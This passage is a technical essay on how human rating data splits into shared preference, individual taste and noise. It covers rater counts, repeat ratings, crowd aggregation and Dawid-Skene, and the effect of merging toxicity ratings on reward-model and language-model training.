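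The 25% figure is useful for predicting a friend's opinion from one's own, and the 50% figure for judging how much a perfect mean rating would leave out.

Kramer and colleagues found still larger gaps. For ratings of how dominant a stranger looked, they put the shared part at 14% using squared correlations and 45% using the beholder index. They suggested that the difference came from how the figures were calculated. The first method squares the correlations and also leaves noise in the total, so inconsistent ratings lower the shared part even when raters have the same taste. It would give 9% for the erratic raters, whose stable preferences are entirely shared.

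Squaring also removes the sign of a correlation. Correlations of 0.5 and −0.5 both become 0.25, so two people with opposite tastes appear to agree. The Princeton researchers restored the minus sign after squaring, although they conceded that a negative share of variance has no clear meaning.

### The same raters can look more or less alike

A group's beholder index can change with the items they rate, because its denominator includes S, which depends on how much the items differ. Suppose a developer discards all the bad answers from a set that the opinionated raters had scored, and S falls from 0.30 to 0.10 while taste stays at 0.30. The index rises from 0.50 to 0.75, even though the raters' opinions haven't changed. The Princeton researchers illustrate this with an example in which nearly everyone would agree when choosing between a supermodel and a goblin, but might disagree when choosing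 between two supermodels.

Research on other judgments supports this. *Determinants of Shared and Idiosyncratic Contributions to Judgments of Faces* (2023) found that the shared part grew when the faces were more diverse and when raters answered yes or no instead of using a longer scale. The shared part was larger than the private part for simple judgments such as masculinity, and smaller for complex ones such as trustworthiness. People agreed very closely on how dangerous objects looked, even though the same objects had divided the Princeton raters on beauty. *Appreciation of singing and speaking voices is highly idiosyncratic* found that preferences for voices were mostly private by every measure of agreement it used.

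The instructions given to raters also matter. Leder and colleagues told the other half of their participants to ignore their own taste and rate the pictures as other people would. For faces, b₁ fell from 0.36 to 0.27, and the average scores from the two groups of women correlated at 0.98. For artworks, b₁ fell from 0.74 to 0.68, and the averages correlated at only 0.64. The women seem to have had a good idea of which faces other people like, but a much weaker idea of which abstract paintings other people like. Noise in the art ratings also rose, from 22.6% to 31.1% of the variance, as expected if people were guessing. Leder and colleagues knew of no adequate way to test whether the changes in b₁ were larger than chance, so the smaller changes deserve little weight.

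For reward modelers, this means that a question such as "which answer is better?" is ambiguous. Some raters may give their own preference, and others may guess what most users want. If many raters guess, the ratings will understate how much raters' own preferences differ, and no later analysis can recover those differences.

### How many raters, items and repeats

Hönekopp's approach comes from generalizability theory, which also helps researchers plan studies. Once a first study has estimated the components, a researcher can work out how well a different design would perform. If k people rate the same items m times each, the reliability of the item means is

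S / (S + T/k + N/(km))

Extra repeats reduce only the effect of noise on the mean rating, while extra people reduce the effects of both noise and taste. With the erratic raters, five people rating twice and ten people rating once both give a reliability of 0.81. With the opinionated raters, ten people rating once still give 0.81, but five people rating twice give only 0.75. A developer who wants only a good mean should therefore spend the money on new raters. Repeats are useful for measuring the differences in taste that the mean leaves out.

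The Princeton researchers simulated 356,400 datasets with known true answers to see how much data this takes. Each dataset had 20 to 100 raters and 10 to 60 items, and each rater scored every item twice. Precision improved little beyond about 60 raters or 30 items. Adding items mainly improved estimates of shared preference, while adding raters mainly improved estimates of taste and leniency. Ten items were too few, and in estimates of how consistent people were, 100 raters with ten items did no better than 20 raters with 20 items.

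They recommend at least 60 raters and 30 items as a general guide, with each person rating each item more than twice. The evidence on repeats comes from a further analysis of 44 students, 19 of whom had rated the beauty of 66 faces ten times, while the other 25 had done the same for 66 objects. The estimates stabilized at around six rounds. With only two, b₁ for the faces ranged from 0.39 to 0.62 depending on which two rounds the researchers used, so the same students could appear to have mostly shared or mostly private taste.

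Six rounds would be expensive and tedious for long chatbot answers. Three rounds with 60 people and 30 items already require 5,400 ratings. If a team can't afford more rounds, the Princeton researchers suggest resampling the data to estimate a range of likely values for each component. This would at least show when two rounds are too few to settle the question.

### When an average of zero hides opposed raters

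Averaging each student's ratings over all ten rounds reduced the noise and raised the students' consistency with themselves to 0.85 for faces and 0.83 for objects. Agreement between two students also rose for faces, from 0.38 with two rounds to 0.49 with ten, but stayed at 0.02 for objects.

The average correlation of 0.02 included many negative correlations between pairs of students, which canceled out the positive ones. Some negative correlations would arise by chance, since with 66 objects the correlation between two unrelated raters has a standard deviation of about 0.12. But an average near zero doesn't show that all the raters' tastes are unrelated, because some may be opposed.

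Suppose 20 people rate a set of objects. Ten like rounded shapes and ten like angular ones, and their ratings correlate at 0.5 within each group and −0.5 between the groups. The average correlation over all 190 pairs of people is −0.03, close to the 0 expected if each person's taste were unrelated to the others'. Variance component analysis would not distinguish the two cases either, because it would show no shared preference and the same amount of personal taste in both. But two scores per object, one for each group, would serve everyone fairly well in the first case, while each person would need their own score in the second. Here too, the correlations between individual pairs would reveal the groups.

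Repeated ratings also help to show whether someone who disagrees with the panel is careless. Among the students who rated faces, those who were more consistent with themselves agreed more with the group. The correlation was 0.82 with two rounds of ratings, which suggests that much of the disagreement about faces came from inconsistent raters. For objects the correlation was weak and negative, so consistent raters were no closer to the group than the others. A developer who drops raters for disagreeing with the average would therefore remove some noise from face ratings, but with objects would mostly be removing people whose tastes differ. It is safer in both cases to drop raters whose own ratings are inconsistent.

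### Political opinions

Political scientists have long argued about whether disagreement in surveys reflects real views. In 1964 Philip Converse noted that many people gave different answers when asked the same question again, which later researchers attributed either to a lack of firm opinions or to poor measurement of them. Lauderdale, Hanretty and Vivyan (2018), in *Decomposing Public Opinion Variation into Ideology, Idiosyncrasy, and Instability*, divided the variation into those three parts. They used a survey in which 1,137 Americans answered 13 policy questions in January 2014, and 513 of them answered again about six weeks later. The options were specific policies, with the status quo in the middle, so people had less room to differ merely in how they used the scale.

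For person i, question j and wave t, their model is

yᵢⱼₜ = βⱼθᵢ + νᵢⱼ + εᵢⱼₜ

Here y is a person's underlying opinion on a question, which the model converts into one of the offered answers using cutoffs. The person's position on a single political scale is θ, and β is how strongly opinion on the question depends on it. Their product is the ideological part of the opinion. The second term, ν, is a stable view that the person's other answers don't predict, which Lauderdale and colleagues call idiosyncrasy. The last term is instability. The cutoffs account for what the public thinks about each question, so no separate term corresponds to shared preference. Ideology and idiosyncrasy together correspond to personal taste.

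On average across the questions, ideology accounted for 14% of the variation, idiosyncrasy for 42% and instability for 45%. More than half of the variation was stable over six weeks, but a single political scale explained only a quarter of that. Adding a second scale raised the share explained by ideology from 14% to 24% and left the share due to instability unchanged.

The distinction between the two stable parts matters for predicting individual preferences. If a person's views follow a general pattern, a researcher can infer their opinion on a new question from a few answers. A stable but idiosyncratic view is just as real, but a researcher will usually learn it only by asking about that issue. People's opinions about marijuana, for example, were stable, but their other answers hardly predicted them. Opinions about unions were unstable and hard to predict.

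Instability also made up more of the variation among people who knew less about politics (51%) than among those who knew more (38%). People who returned for the second wave were somewhat better informed than those who didn't, so the average of 45% is probably too low for the public as a whole. Some of the instability was about how far policy should go, not in which direction. When Lauderdale and colleagues reduced the answers to three categories, one for each side of the status quo and one for the status quo, ideology's share of the variation rose to 20% and instability's share fell by the same amount.

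### Memory and changes of mind

Repetition separates taste from noise only if the second rating is a fresh judgment. A person who remembers giving a 2 may give another 2 to be consistent, even if the first was a slip. The slip then appears in both of that person's ratings and in nobody else's, so the analysis counts it as taste.

The effect can be large. Suppose the erratic raters copy their first rating a quarter of the time and otherwise judge afresh. Their repeat correlation rises from 0.30 to 0.475 (0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.30), while the inter-rater correlation stays at 0.30. The beholder index becomes 1 − 0.30/0.475, or 0.37, even though these raters have no personal taste.

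Schwarz, Revilla and Weber (2020), in *Memory Effects in Repeated Survey Questions*, asked people to reproduce an answer they had given about 20 minutes and 127 questions earlier. Sixty percent could. Many of them could have done so by thinking about the question again, so the researchers estimated how often this happens from people who said they didn't remember their answer. They concluded that an estimated 17% succeeded through memory. Some participants also spent a minute judging the grammar of as many sentences as they could, a task meant to disrupt memory, but it made no difference.

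People remember fewer of their earlier answers after a longer gap. In an older Dutch study, about 70% of people repeated their answer correctly after nine minutes and about 40% after two weeks. Rettig and Struminskaya (2023), in *Memory Effects in Online Panel Surveys*, tested members of a German panel after four months and found that most could not remember their answers, though they were more likely to remember extreme ones. The researchers concluded that memory causes little error after a gap of that length.

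The Princeton raters had no gap between rounds, so memory may have raised their repeat correlations. The figure of 0.07 for the patterns is only limited evidence against this, because grids of random colors look alike and people would struggle to remember how they rated each one. Faces and objects are easier to recognize, so memory could have had more effect on those ratings. However, Leder and colleagues waited a week and still found repeat correlations of 0.71 and 0.80.

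People with Alzheimer's disease provide better evidence that taste can persist without memory. Halpern, Ly and colleagues (2008), in *I Know What I Like*, had patients and healthy people judge paintings twice, two weeks apart. The patients did not remember the paintings, yet their preferences were about as stable as the healthy group's. In people who do remember, memory may still make judgments more consistent than their tastes warrant.

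Waiting longer creates the opposite problem, since people's tastes may change. Pugach, Leder and Graham (2017), in *How Stable Are Human Aesthetic Preferences Across the Lifespan?*, asked people aged 3 to 99 to rank sets of eight pictures twice, two weeks apart. Undergraduates were the most stable group, but even they moved each picture by about one place on average. Children under seven moved pictures by about two places, compared with the 2.6 expected from random ranking. Two sessions are not enough to tell how much of this movement was a change of taste and how much was indecision between pictures the person liked about equally. Lauderdale and colleagues' 45% figure for instability has the same limitation, because it includes any real change of opinion over the six weeks.

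A third round can separate the two, by a line of reasoning that goes back to Converse. Pure noise is no worse over a long gap than over a short one, so all three correlations between rounds should be equal. If opinions drift, the first and third rounds should agree less than neighboring rounds do. The sociologist David Heise turned this into a formula in 1969:

repeat correlation without drift = r₁₂ × r₂₃ / r₁₃

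Suppose neighboring rounds correlate at 0.50 and the first and third at 0.42. The formula gives 0.25/0.42, or 0.60, so noise accounts for 40% of the variance in a single round, rather than the 50% suggested by two rounds alone. If the first and third rounds also correlated at 0.50, the formula would give 0.50, with no sign of drift. The formula assumes that people are equally careful in every round, which may not be true if they grow bored of rating the same items.

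## Crowds that estimate facts and crowds that express tastes

Few datasets contain even two rounds of ratings. If a question has a right answer, researchers can see what averaging removed without asking anyone twice, because they can compare the individual answers and their average with the truth. The best-known case comes from a livestock show in Plymouth, England, where visitors paid sixpence to guess how much an ox would weigh after slaughter and dressing. The statistician Francis Galton borrowed the entry cards and found 787 usable.

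In *Vox Populi*, Galton (1907) reported that a crowd's middle guess of an ox's weight was 1,207 pounds and the true weight was 1,198. Wallis (2014), in *Revisiting Francis Galton's Forecasting Competition*, went through Galton's papers and found small copying errors in both numbers. The true weight was 1,197 pounds and the middle guess was 1,208. The mean guess was 1,197, so it was correct to the pound, although individual guesses had a standard deviation of 61.9 pounds.

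### The crowd's error and its members' errors

Let gᵢ be one person's guess, ḡ the mean guess and θ the true weight. A person's error has two parts:

gᵢ − θ = (gᵢ − ḡ) + (ḡ − θ)

Squaring this gives the square of each part and a cross term, 2(gᵢ − ḡ)(ḡ − θ). Averaged over everyone, the cross term is zero, because deviations from a mean cancel out. Rearranging the rest gives

(ḡ − θ)² = (1/n) Σ (gᵢ − θ)² − (1/n) Σ (gᵢ − ḡ)²

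The squared error of the crowd's average guess equals the average squared error of the individual guesses minus the variance of the guesses. For the ox, this is 3,831 − 3,831 = 0. The earlier split of the reward model's loss uses the same algebra, with the reward in place of the true weight.

The equation holds for any set of guesses, so in squared error the mean can never do worse than the average member of the crowd, though it can still be far from the truth. If every competitor had guessed 50 pounds heavier, the variance would still be 3,831, but the average squared error would be 6,331 and the mean would be wrong by 50 pounds. The mean is accurate when the members' errors fall on both sides of the truth and largely cancel. With independent errors and no common bias, the mean of 787 such guesses would typically miss by 61.9/√787, or 2.2 pounds. Galton thought that the fee discouraged joke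 entries, that the prize encouraged effort, and that no speeches swayed anyone.

The equation also needs a true value. Galton compared the competitors to voters, and supposed that an average voter was about as well equipped to judge most political issues as an average competitor was to judge the ox. But voters also disagree because they want different things. Suppose each person has their own right answer, θᵢ, and reports it without error. If we use the mean to predict every individual's answer, the average squared error is

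(1/n) Σ (θᵢ − θ̄)²

When people estimate a fact, the variance term is the error that averaging removes, but when they report their tastes, the same term is the error from using the average to predict each person's rating.

### Inferring the answers and the error rates together

Some of Galton's competitors were butchers and farmers, whose guesses probably deserved more weight than a casual visitor's. A developer may likewise want to give good raters more weight, but it is hard to identify them without the correct answers. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, proposed a solution for patient records, in which several observers may record the same thing differently.

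Their method estimates an error table for each rater, showing how often the rater gives each label when the true answer is, say, "good" or "bad". Toloka's *DawidSkene*, the documentation for a software version of the method, describes two alternating steps. One uses the current error tables to calculate how probable each answer is for each item:

P(true answer is c) ∝ (overall frequency of c) × (product over raters of the probability of their label if c is true)

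The other step uses those probabilities to recalculate the frequencies and the error tables. The two steps repeat until the estimates settle, often starting from the vote share for each item.

Suppose five people, A to E, label 20 chatbot answers. All five dislike incorrect answers. A, B and C also dislike jokes, but D and E don't mind them. Everyone labels carefully and would give the same labels again next month.

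| Chatbot answers | A, B and C | D and E |
|---|---|---|
| 8 correct, no joke | good | good |
| 8 correct, with a joke | bad | good |
| 4 incorrect | bad | bad |

At the start, each answer with a joke has a 0.40 probability of being good, since two of five raters liked it. The expected number of good answers is therefore 8 + 8 × 0.40 = 11.2. Rater A calls 3.2 of these bad, an error rate of 0.286. The expected number of bad answers is 8.8, and D calls 4.8 of them good, an error rate of 0.545. For an answer with a joke, the next step compares

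good: 0.56 × 0.286³ × 1² = 0.013

bad: 0.44 × 1³ × 0.545² = 0.131

The probability that the answer is good falls from 0.40 to 0.013/(0.013 + 0.131), or 0.09, and then to 0.001 after another round. The method eventually gives all eight answers with jokes a probability of 0 of being good. It estimates that A, B and C never make mistakes, and that D and E call eight of the 12 bad answers good.

Someone who shared A's taste but carelessly overlooked the faults in eight of the bad answers would get exactly the same error table as D. The method also uses these tables to label new answers. If only A, D and E rate another answer with a joke, D and E, who like jokes, call it good, but the method labels it bad because, according to A's error table, A never calls a good answer bad. If a third person who likes jokes had taken C's place at the start, the method would have labeled the answers with jokes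 good and treated A and B as the unreliable raters.

The calculation multiplies the raters' probabilities together, which is valid only if their errors are independent once the true answer is known. Developers can notice the problem by checking whether raters make the same errors on the same items. If D and E were each overlooking faults at random in two-thirds of the 12 bad answers, they would disagree on about five of them, but they never disagree. When raters with high error rates make the same "errors" on the same items, they may share a taste, or they may have misread the instructions in the same way.

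### How many non-experts match an expert

Simple averaging can work well even without error tables. In *Cheap and Fast — But is it Good?*, Snow, O'Connor and colleagues (2008) had ten non-experts on Mechanical Turk rate each of 100 news headlines for six emotions and for how positive or negative it was. Six experts had already rated the headlines. The researchers correlated each expert's ratings with the mean of the other five, then checked how many non-experts' ratings they had to average to agree with the experts equally well.

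| Quality rated | One expert | Mean of ten non-experts | Non-experts needed to match one expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 0.459 | 0.675 | 2 |
| Disgust | 0.583 | 0.746 | 2 |
| Sadness | 0.645 | 0.776 | 2 |
| Positive or negative | 0.759 | 0.844 | 5 |
| Joy | 0.596 | 0.632 | 7 |
| Surprise | 0.464 | 0.496 | 9 |
| Fear | 0.711 | 0.689 | more than 10 |

Across all seven ratings, the average was four. All 7,000 non-expert ratings together cost two dollars.

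Averaging reduces both individual taste and noise, so a panel can match an expert even if none of its members can. Experts agreed with each other at only 0.459 on anger, which was easy for two non-experts to match. The comparison also used the experts' average opinion as its standard, and that may differ from what other readers feel.

Another of Snow and colleagues' tasks did have right answers. Workers read 177 passages containing the word "president" and chose whether it meant the head of a company, the head of another country, or the President of the United States. The majority vote differed from the official label only once, on a passage about the Egyptian president. The official label was head of a company, which nine of ten workers had rejected. Anyone who reads the passage can see that the workers were right. If nine of ten people found a headline less frightening than an expert did,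 rereading the headline wouldn't settle who was right.

### Using a crowd to predict one's own taste

A crowd's average can still help a person predict what they will like. Johannes Müller-Trede and three colleagues tested this in *The Wisdom of Crowds in Matters of Taste*. In one experiment, 108 people rated how much they liked pieces of music from many genres. In another, people watched clips from short films, predicted how much they would enjoy the full films, and then saw and rated them a week later. In both experiments, simple averages of other people's judgments predicted an individual's tastes well, according to *Taste Test*, a summary in IESE Insight from the business school where Müller-Trede worked.

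The opinionated raters from the earlier examples show how this is possible. Their taste variance is 0.30 and their noise variance is 0.40. If one of them judges a film from a short clip, the squared error of that judgment, compared with the person's stable preference, averages 0.40. The mean of ten other people's judgments has an average squared error of

0.30 + (0.30 + 0.40)/10 = 0.37

where the first 0.30 comes from the person's own departure from shared preference. The crowd does slightly better than the person does alone. The two errors are independent, so averaging the person's judgment with the crowd's reduces the error to (0.40 + 0.37)/4, or 0.19.

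The advantage disappears when people know the film well. If the noise variance falls to 0.10 for everyone, a person's own judgment has an error of 0.10 and an equal mix with the crowd has an error of 0.11. The crowd can then help only if it gets less weight or if its members' tastes are closer to the person's own. IESE Insight similarly advises that almost any outside opinion helps with something unfamiliar, but that it is better to ask people with similar tastes about something familiar. It adds that 10 to 15 opinions may be enough if the group balances similarity and diversity well.

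### When similar people predict better than everyone

Finding people with similar tastes takes data. Analytis, Barkoczi and Herzog measured how much in *Social learning strategies for matters of taste* (2017). They used ratings from 14,000 people who had each scored the same 100 jokes from −10 to 10. They divided these people into communities of 250 and set aside 25 jokes for testing. They then used a computer to predict which of two test jokes each person preferred, based on the ratings of others in the community. To find people with similar tastes, the program compared ratings of 5 to 75 of the other jokes.

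The simplest strategy averaged everyone's ratings. Others copied the person most similar to the target, averaged the ratings of the ten most similar people, averaged the ratings of everyone whose ratings correlated positively with the target's, or weighted people's ratings in proportion to their similarity to the target. Copying a random person gave the right answer for about 54% of pairs, so people's senses of humor overlapped only a little.

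With very few jokes to compare, the best strategy for more than four-fifths of people was to average either everyone's ratings or only those that correlated positively with their own. After about 15 jokes, the ten most similar people and the similarity-weighted average began to do better than the whole crowd. With 75 jokes, the two broad averages were best for only 10% of people. Copying the single most similar person was almost never the best choice, even with all 75.

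Analytis and colleagues explain this as a trade-off between bias and variance. The crowd's average is a biased prediction for anyone with unusual tastes, and more data about that person doesn't help. But it avoids the variance that comes from estimating how similar people are. Although a strategy based on similar people has less bias, it often picks people who look similar only by chance when they have rated few of the same jokes.

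The size of this problem depends on the standard deviation of a chance correlation, which is about 1/√(m − 1) for m jokes. The real correlations between people averaged 0.11, with a standard deviation of about 0.13 for a typical person.

| Jokes in common | Chance variation in the correlation | Share of variation in apparent similarity that is real |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.50 | 6% |
| 15 | 0.27 | 19% |
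| 75 | 0.12 | 56% |

The shares are upper limits because the 0.13 also includes some chance variation. With five jokes to compare, the similarity between a person and their closest match among 249 others is mostly due to chance. Averaging more people makes up for some of these mistaken matches. The best group size was about 100 when there were few jokes to compare and about 30 when there were many.

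The crowd's average also suits some people better than others. It predicted more than 70% of choices for people whose tastes were close to everyone else's. If those people were also about equally similar to everyone, strategies based on similarity did no better than the average with any amount of data in the experiment. For people whose ratings correlated negatively with others' on average, the crowd's average did worse than chance. These people gained most from finding a few others like themselves, particularly if they were much more similar to some people than to others.

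Each person rated each joke only once, so a low average correlation with others could mean unusual taste or careless clicking. The strategies offer a partial test. Someone who clicked at random would have correlations close to zero with everyone else (standard deviation about 0.08), and the ratings of similar people couldn't predict that person's ratings of new jokes. If they can, the person must have a real taste that some others share. A developer could therefore find some of the taste in a single round of ratings if the same people rate many of the same items, but taste that nobody else shares would still look like noise.

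### Estimating the spread of opinion from a few raters

A developer may want to predict how ratings are distributed across a population rather than how any one person will rate. In *Granular feedback merits sophisticated aggregation*, Kagrecha, Marklund and colleagues (2025) studied how many raters this takes. They had 39 people in Thailand answer 1,020 questions about social attitudes, such as how comfortable they felt discussing politics with relatives of other generations, with answers ranging from −5 to 5. They then used the answers of up to 18 people to predict the distribution of answers from another 19.

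Their simple method mixed the observed distribution with the average distribution across all questions. For any cutoff y, its estimate was

share at or below y = γ × (usual share) + (1 − γ) × (share among the sampled raters)

with γ chosen to give the best predictions. The alternative was a small neural network that received each person's score and learned from other questions how those scores related to the distribution. The researchers repeated the comparison after converting the answers to a five-point scale and to a binary one, where they assigned neutral answers to either side at random.

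| Scale | Raters the network needed to match 18 under the simple method |
|---|---|
| Binary | about 17 |
| Five-point | about 10 |
| Eleven-point | 54% fewer |

The difference arises because the simple method ignores the sizes of the scores and each rater's habits. To estimate how many people score 0 or below, it counts only which side of 0 each rater is on, so it treats scores of −5, −1, 1 and 5 the same as −1, −1, 1 and 1. The network can use the sizes and learn the habits. If one rater is usually harsh, a −1 from that person may suggest that most people will give positive scores. Binary answers provide little extra information for the network to use.

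Kagrecha and colleagues argue that this matters for reward modeling because several well-known projects asked people how strongly they preferred one answer, then trained mainly on which answer they preferred. With a loss closer to the one used for reward models, the network needed 29% fewer raters on the five-point scale. The overall reduction is smaller because the network's own training also requires ratings. In their example of 10,000 questions, the simple method uses 20 ratings per question, or 200,000 in total. The network uses 14 per question, plus 20 extra ratings on each of 1,000 training questions, for a total of 160,000, which is 20% fewer.

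That example depends on collecting 20 ratings per question, far more than the one to five in the preference datasets described earlier. The researchers also didn't train a reward model, but assumed that equally accurate merged labels would produce equally good reward models. Their target was the distribution of single ratings, including their noise.

### More items or more raters per item

With a fixed budget, each extra rating of one item means one fewer rating of another. The best number of ratings per item depends heavily on what the developer wants to measure.

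The case for one rating per item is strongest when the aim is to rank systems. Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Don't Label Twice*, considered two classifiers, programs that sort items into categories, here with two options. If one is more accurate by a margin ε, and a human label is correct with probability q, the better classifier's expected lead on a test is

(2q − 1)ε

With q = 0.8, the lead is 0.6ε. A majority vote of three people is correct with probability 0.896, which raises the lead by 32%, to 0.792ε. But the same budget pays for only a third as many items, which raises the random error in the measured lead by about 73% (a factor of √3). Collecting one label on three times as many items is therefore more likely to identify the better classifier.

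Dorner and Hardt proved that, when comparing two classifiers, collecting one label per item is best once the budget is large enough. They checked nearly five billion smaller cases by computer and found no exception. The result can fail if label errors happen to favor the worse classifier or if new items are expensive. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) found the same pattern in real evaluations, where rankings were more stable with one rating per document than with two ratings on half as many documents. But the theorem defines the correct label as the majority opinion of the whole rater population, so if 40% of people sincerely prefer the other answer, their labels count as errors.

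It is less clear whether repeated labels help when training a classifier. Lin, Mausam and Weld (2014), in *To Re(label), or Not To Re(label)*, simulated workers who were right 55% of the time on 12 real datasets and found that repeated labels helped on five. They helped most with small budgets and with flexible classifiers, which can memorize wrong labels. In one simulation where workers were right 75% of the time, single labels overtook repeated labels at a budget of about 60,000. Reward models are very flexible, which suggests repeated labels would help, but Dorner and Hardt mention evidence that single labels are better for training modern language models with realistic amounts of noise.

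More raters per item are better for comparing how well systems match the full range of human answers. Pandita and Homan (2026), in *Toward a Human-Centered and Perspective-Aware Framework for Reproducible ML Evaluation*, simulated tests of two systems, one that matched human responses exactly and one that matched them with some distortion. They compared the systems by both the most common label for each item and the full distribution of labels. The table shows the number of raters per item that gave the clearest result at the smallest budget with a statistically significant difference.

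| Dataset | Possible labels | Most common label: raters per item (total ratings) | Full distribution: raters per item (total ratings) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 2 | 1 (2,500) | 120 (1,000) |
| DICES | 3 | 1 (1,000) | 80 (500) |
| D3code | 2 | 2 (2,500) | 140 (1,000) |
| Jobs, question 1 | 5 | 1 (250) | 40 (250) |
| Jobs, question 3 | 12 | 100 (500) | 240 (250) |

Pandita and Homan complain that the usual practice of collecting three to five labels per item comes from research on training (they cite Snow and colleagues), not evaluation. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) found that, with the total number of ratings fixed, collecting as many as 100 per item could give more reproducible results than collecting fewer. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) reached a similar conclusion by resampling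 real ratings.

The table's budgets for full distributions are probably too small for testing real chatbots. Dividing the total by the raters per item leaves between one and eight items. That can be enough in a simulation that distorts one system's responses on every item, but a real chatbot may differ from a competitor only on certain kinds of request, and eight items could easily miss all of them.

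The large number of raters also results partly from how these studies score a match. Suppose 60% of people call an answer helpful. One model predicts a vote share of 0.6, and another predicts 1. If we collect a single label, recorded as 1 or 0, and score each model by its absolute difference from that label, the accurate model has an average error of 0.48 and the overconfident one 0.40. With hundreds of raters, the observed share would be close to 0.6, and the accurate model would have the lower error.

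Squared error gives the right ranking even with one label per item. If p is the true vote share and p̂ the prediction, the expected squared error is

(p̂ − p)² + p(1 − p)

The second term is the same for both models. The accurate model scores 0.24 and the overconfident one scores 0.40. With a suitable scoring method, a developer can therefore use one label on each of many items to compare models that predict vote shares.

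With one label per item, a developer can't tell how much people disagree. Two labels per item from different people are enough to estimate average disagreement across a dataset, because they differ with probability 2p(1 − p), where p is the share of people who would vote one way. The developer needs many more labels per item to find out which items divide people. If the true share is 0.6, the observed share has a standard deviation of 0.22 with five raters and 0.05 with 100.

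## Toxicity ratings combined in five ways: what training keeps

A developer who has several ratings per item can train on each rating separately or merge them first. Ali and colleagues tested both options on their ratings of chatbot answers to prompts about gender, some of them insulting. Participants had rated five qualities, giving 27,375 ratings, but the test used only the 5,475 ratings of toxicity. For these, people marked on a five-point scale how much they agreed that an answer was toxic, meaning rude, disrespectful or threatening. The toxicity ratings covered 1,761 answers, with an average of 3.1 people rating each.

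The researchers prepared the toxicity ratings in five ways and used each version to train the same seven language models. GPT-4o-mini then scored the toxicity of the trained models' answers from 0 to 1. The table shows the average change from the models' scores before this training.

| Treatment | Labels left (estimate) | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| Keep all ratings | 5,475 | −0.242 |
| Mean rating, rounded to the nearest point | 1,761 | −0.229 |
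| Majority vote, ties broken at random | 1,761 | −0.158 |
| One rater per answer | 1,761 | −0.146 |
| Full consensus only | about 260 | −0.039 |

The middle column is an estimate from the totals because neither the paper nor its supplement gives the number of training examples for each treatment. Keeping all ratings was about 53% more effective than majority vote and about six times as effective as requiring full consensus. Requiring consensus removed the roughly 85% of answers on which raters differed, so its result doesn't show that agreement makes poor training data. A fair test would compare the 260 or so unanimous answers with the same number chosen at random.

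Ali and colleagues show 95% confidence intervals for the treatments in a chart but don't give the numbers. They report that keeping all ratings consistently beat the consensus-based and one-rater treatments, and that averaging did about as well as keeping all ratings, with a gap of 0.013. In a different comparison in the same paper, a gap of that size had a p-value of 0.743, which is no evidence of a difference. The intervals account for differences between the seven models, but all seven learned from the same people's ratings, so the intervals don't show how much the results would change with a new group of raters.

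All seven models were "uncensored" versions, which refuse fewer requests than ordinary chatbots, so they had more room to become less toxic. Reducing their toxicity doesn't seem to have damaged them in other ways. On a 1,000-question test of general knowledge, keeping all ratings changed their average score by only 0.1 percentage points, while majority vote and full consensus each lowered it by about one point.

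Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement "carries meaningful signal" because keeping the ratings and averaging them both gave strong results. The averaging result does not fit this explanation well. Averaging turns ratings of 1, 3 and 5 into the same label as 3, 3 and 3, so the labels contain no record of disagreement, yet they achieved 95% of the reduction.

The simpler explanation is that averaging canceled errors. Agreement on toxicity was 0.38 among women and the same among men, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. If this measure behaves like ICC(1), the Spearman–Brown formula gives a reliability of 0.65 for the mean of three ratings, whether people differ through carelessness or taste. The researchers had already removed about a quarter of their recruits for failing attention checks, answering too fast or giving suspiciously uniform ratings, so inattention may explain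 less of the disagreement than usual. But GPT-4o-mini gave each answer a single toxicity score, so a language model got no credit for satisfying people with unusual views, and we can't tell from this experiment whether any treatment preserved those views.

### Why all ratings and their mean give the same reward

The near-tie is what we should expect from the usual training losses. Suppose item i has nᵢ ratings sᵢⱼ with mean s̄ᵢ, and the reward model gives the item a single score rᵢ. Summing the earlier formula for squared error over all the items gives

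Σᵢ Σⱼ (rᵢ − sᵢⱼ)² = Σᵢ nᵢ (rᵢ − s̄ᵢ)² + Σᵢ Σⱼ (sᵢⱼ − s̄ᵢ)²

As before, the last term doesn't depend on the reward, so the scores that minimize the error on all the ratings also minimize the error on the means, if each mean is weighted by nᵢ.

For votes the match is even closer. Let vᵢⱼ be 1 if rater j prefers the first answer in comparison i and 0 otherwise, let pᵢ be the vote share, and let dᵢ be the difference in reward. The loss for choices, which is a form of cross-entropy, contains each vote only as a multiplier, so the votes add up:

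Σⱼ −[vᵢⱼ log σ(dᵢ) + (1 − vᵢⱼ) log(1 − σ(dᵢ))] = −nᵢ [pᵢ log σ(dᵢ) + (1 − pᵢ) log(1 − σ(dᵢ))]

Five separate votes and one vote share counted five times give the same loss at every possible dᵢ. Their gradients are therefore also the same, so training changes the model in the same direction.

Both results hold only if the reward model has no information about who gave each rating. A personal reward model can score an answer with a joke lower for Ana than for someone else, so averaging the ratings removes information it could learn from. Averaging also removes information that a distributional reward model trained on scores uses, because its loss depends on the spread of those scores. An ordinary reward model gives an answer the same score for everyone, so keeping the ratings separate doesn't help it represent disagreement between raters.

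The weights matter when items have different numbers of raters. Suppose a reward model can't distinguish two answers and has to give them the same score. Five people gave the first answer a mean of 2, and two people gave the second a mean of 4. Training on all seven ratings gives a score of 18/7, or about 2.57, while training on the two means with equal weight gives 3. If the model could score the answers separately, it would reach 2 and 4 either way.

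The best possible scores are the same, but a particular training run may not reach them. Separate ratings give noisier updates if they appear in different training batches. A developer who counts every rating as a new example may also train on each item three times as often without noticing, which gives a flexible model more chances to memorize it.

### Graded labels

The same reasoning applies to labels between 0 and 1, such as 0.75 for "slightly better". The developers of Llama 3 collected four levels of preference but treated the top two alike and discarded the rest, according to Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*. The researchers wanted to know what such merging costs. They assume only that a label Z is unbiased, which means that its average over raters equals the share of the population who prefer the first answer:

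E[Z] = P(a random person prefers the first answer)

The loss is linear in the label, so its expected value depends only on the label's mean, E[Z]. With unlimited data, yes-or-no votes, five-level labels and exact vote shares therefore all have the same best reward model.

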